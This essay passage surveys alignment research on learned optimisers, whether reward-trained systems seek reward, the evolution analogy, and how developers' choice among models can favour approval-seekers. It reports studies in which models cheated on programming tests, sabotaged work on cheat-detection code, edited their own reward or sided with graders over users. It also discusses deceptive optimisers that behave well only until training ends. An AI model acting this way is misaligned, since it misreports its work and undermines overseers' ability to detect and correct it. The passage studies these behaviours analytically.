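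Later experiments with the video game CoinRun produced a simple mismatch of this kind. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The agent may not have been a learned optimiser, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

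Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to be more likely when the task is too varied for memorised responses and the system has enough computation to search for good actions while it runs. Training that favours simple solutions also helps, because an objective and a search method can take up less room than a long list of rules. But limited computation makes memorised rules more likely. This is much the same trade-off as the break-even rule for flexible behaviour, but within one network rather than across lineages.

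The main concern in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a learned optimiser that understands it is in training. If it cares about what happens after training and expects its developers to stop modifying it at some point, it has a reason to behave as they want until then. Ofria's organisms also behaved differently when tested, but only because selection had removed those that didn't. A deceptive learned optimiser would plan to behave differently, and might do so even if none of its ancestors had.

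Such a system could have almost any goal. An argument that it would seek resources has to rely on instrumental convergence rather than selection, and Tarsney's doubts about how much instrumental convergence predicts apply here too.

### Does a system trained on reward want reward?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a system this way doesn't necessarily make it a reward optimiser. By this he means an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded, like a person who would choose the pleasure of pizza over eating pizza.

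Turner argues that reward makes a network more likely to repeat what it did just before the reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, for example, becomes more likely to recognise rubbish and pick it up. It may later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, but training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not to think about the button. If the robot pressed the button itself, its goals would change and it would tidy less, so a robot with the goal of tidying has a reason to leave the button alone.

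He anticipates the reply that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, and answers that it selects equally for whatever goes with reward. If a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

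Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion that followed. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. The two policies lead to different actions wherever the reward is imperfect. For example, a human grader who can't spot a subtle error gives full marks to an answer that only looks right, so an agent that aims for high marks will sometimes outscore one that aims for the truth.

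Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, thought an agent could come to want to complete the task, get the reward or both, because the two nearly always go together early in training. If it mainly wants to complete the task and becomes capable enough to understand its situation, it may avoid trying the actions that would teach it to want reward. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible if small differences between reward and task keep turning up, because the agent would then have constant opportunities to learn from them.

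A co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) said the paper's account of deception already depended on seeing reward as something that strengthens existing behaviour. On this view, Turner was objecting more to how people talk about reward than to the account itself. Turner thought people who agreed with him in principle still reasoned as if training would produce reward optimisers.

Turner later restricted his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model that predicts future rewards. He had also noted that he hadn't analysed systems that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, as language models do. Their training text describes rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat, so they can have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely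 than he first thought, though he still doesn't expect it to become a system's main goal without deliberate encouragement.

### What human evolution is evidence for

Turner uses human evolution to show that selection for something needn't produce a desire for it. Others use it as a warning about AI. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, predicted in 2022 that AI systems would at some point go through a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities quickly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept them safe stop working. He and Yudkowsky repeat the comparison with evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but people with modern technology pursue other things.

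Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and AI training have different structures. Evolution makes a small change to a species' genes, each animal then learns for a lifetime, and nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned would have accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. He thinks this explains the sudden growth in human abilities. AI developers have no similar mass of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their computation into one large training run instead of millions of small ones.

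Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems could speed up AI research or collect new data to improve their own skills. But he expects that developers will be able to study these processes as they happen and that most safety methods will keep working.

He also rejects the comparison between values. People who use contraception learned their desires in the modern environment, not the ancestral one, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one system before and after its release. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes made the related point that the brain's reward system responds to things like hunger, sex and friendship, not to genetic fitness. A person who doesn't maximise fitness therefore hasn't departed from what their brain rewarded.

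*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets too high a standard. If fully explaining one historical case made it irrelevant to every case with a different mechanism, people would have to give up most arguments from precedent. Pope's explanation of the human case is also questionable. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching older ones, so culture alone can't be what set humans apart. The explanation also needs to cover why human culture accumulates so much more.

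Pope and Byrnes are right about which parts of evolution and AI training correspond. Evolution shaped inborn reward systems rather than training adult minds directly. Those systems did end up in a new environment, as when people with an inborn taste for sugar gained access to cheap sweets. Their nearest equivalent in AI is the training recipe, meaning the data, the reward function and the network design. Human evolution is therefore decent evidence that selecting recipes by their results can produce learners that don't pursue those results. It is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent does to one network under a given recipe.

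Even the comparison with a person's own learning has limits. Christiano pointed out that much more goes on in a human brain than learning from reward, and doubted that reward alone could explain the fear of death or what parents want for their children.

### What trained models come to pursue

Experiments on trained models are more direct evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit early in a way that counted as passing. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the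 work in 12% of cases.

Changing the instructions largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but was much less likely to generalise to sabotage. Training rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, yet the resulting models differed. So one can't infer a model's motives just from what its training rewarded, and a theory that only tracks which behaviour does well will miss part of what shapes those motives.

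The study shows that harmful tendencies can arise in one network without competition among lineages. But the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and told the model how to cheat, so the 12% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary models. They also didn't find that the model had a goal of being copied. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks edited their own reward in far less than 1% of the trials where they had the chance.

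It is hard to tell whether a model cares about the task or the grader, because both motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a way to separate the two motives. Researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and then measured how often the models did what each party preferred.

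They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader on both programming and alignment tasks, and did so more as the run went on. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33% in the original model and 86% in a version they had trained to cheat.

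This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only strengthens habits of doing the task. It doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because doing what a grader prefers is different from valuing the reward for its own sake. A model might treat the grader's preferences as a clue to what counts as a good answer. The o3 versions were unfinished, and safety training might have changed the result.

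Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several such targets. Reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that leads to well-rewarded behaviour without a long chain of reasoning, and some other goals share these features. A model might instead want developers to keep and deploy it. Such a model would be close to the agent in premise 3, which pursues its own selection, except that a single training run would have produced it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives with nearly identical effects in training can have very different effects after release. It also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as the system reflects on them.

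### Choosing among finished models

Apart from what happens within a training run, developers also choose among the resulting models. They train several versions, release some, abandon others and use the successful ones as starting points for new models. This is selection in the ordinary sense, because the versions differ, later ones inherit from earlier ones, and some are copied more than others.

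Selecting among systems can make a rare trait much more likely in the one that is chosen. Suppose that one training run in 20 produces a model that cares about its graders' approval and not about the task. A company trains ten models independently and releases the one with the best score. If approval-seekers always score higher than the others, the chance that the company releases one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they tend to score the same as the others, the chance is 5%. Each model got its motive in training, but the company's choice can greatly affect which motive users encounter.

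The choice can also affect how later models acquire their motives. If the company fine-tunes the winner to make its next model, or trains the next model on the winner's answers, approval-seeking may carry over. Neander's point then applies, because the next training run starts from a model that already has the motive and can build on it. Developers also keep training recipes that gave good results, so a recipe that tends to produce approval-seekers could spread between projects. When only a few companies make such choices, luck may outweigh a small advantage, but the advantage in this example is large.

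Sober's defenders could still say that a model with a different parent would have been a different model, but this is less persuasive for AI than for organisms. A company planning to release version 5 of its assistant would probably have done so whichever candidate it had kept as version 4, so we can sensibly ask why the version 5 it did release seeks approval. Part of the answer is that version 4 sought approval, and the company chose it over nine other candidates because of its score.
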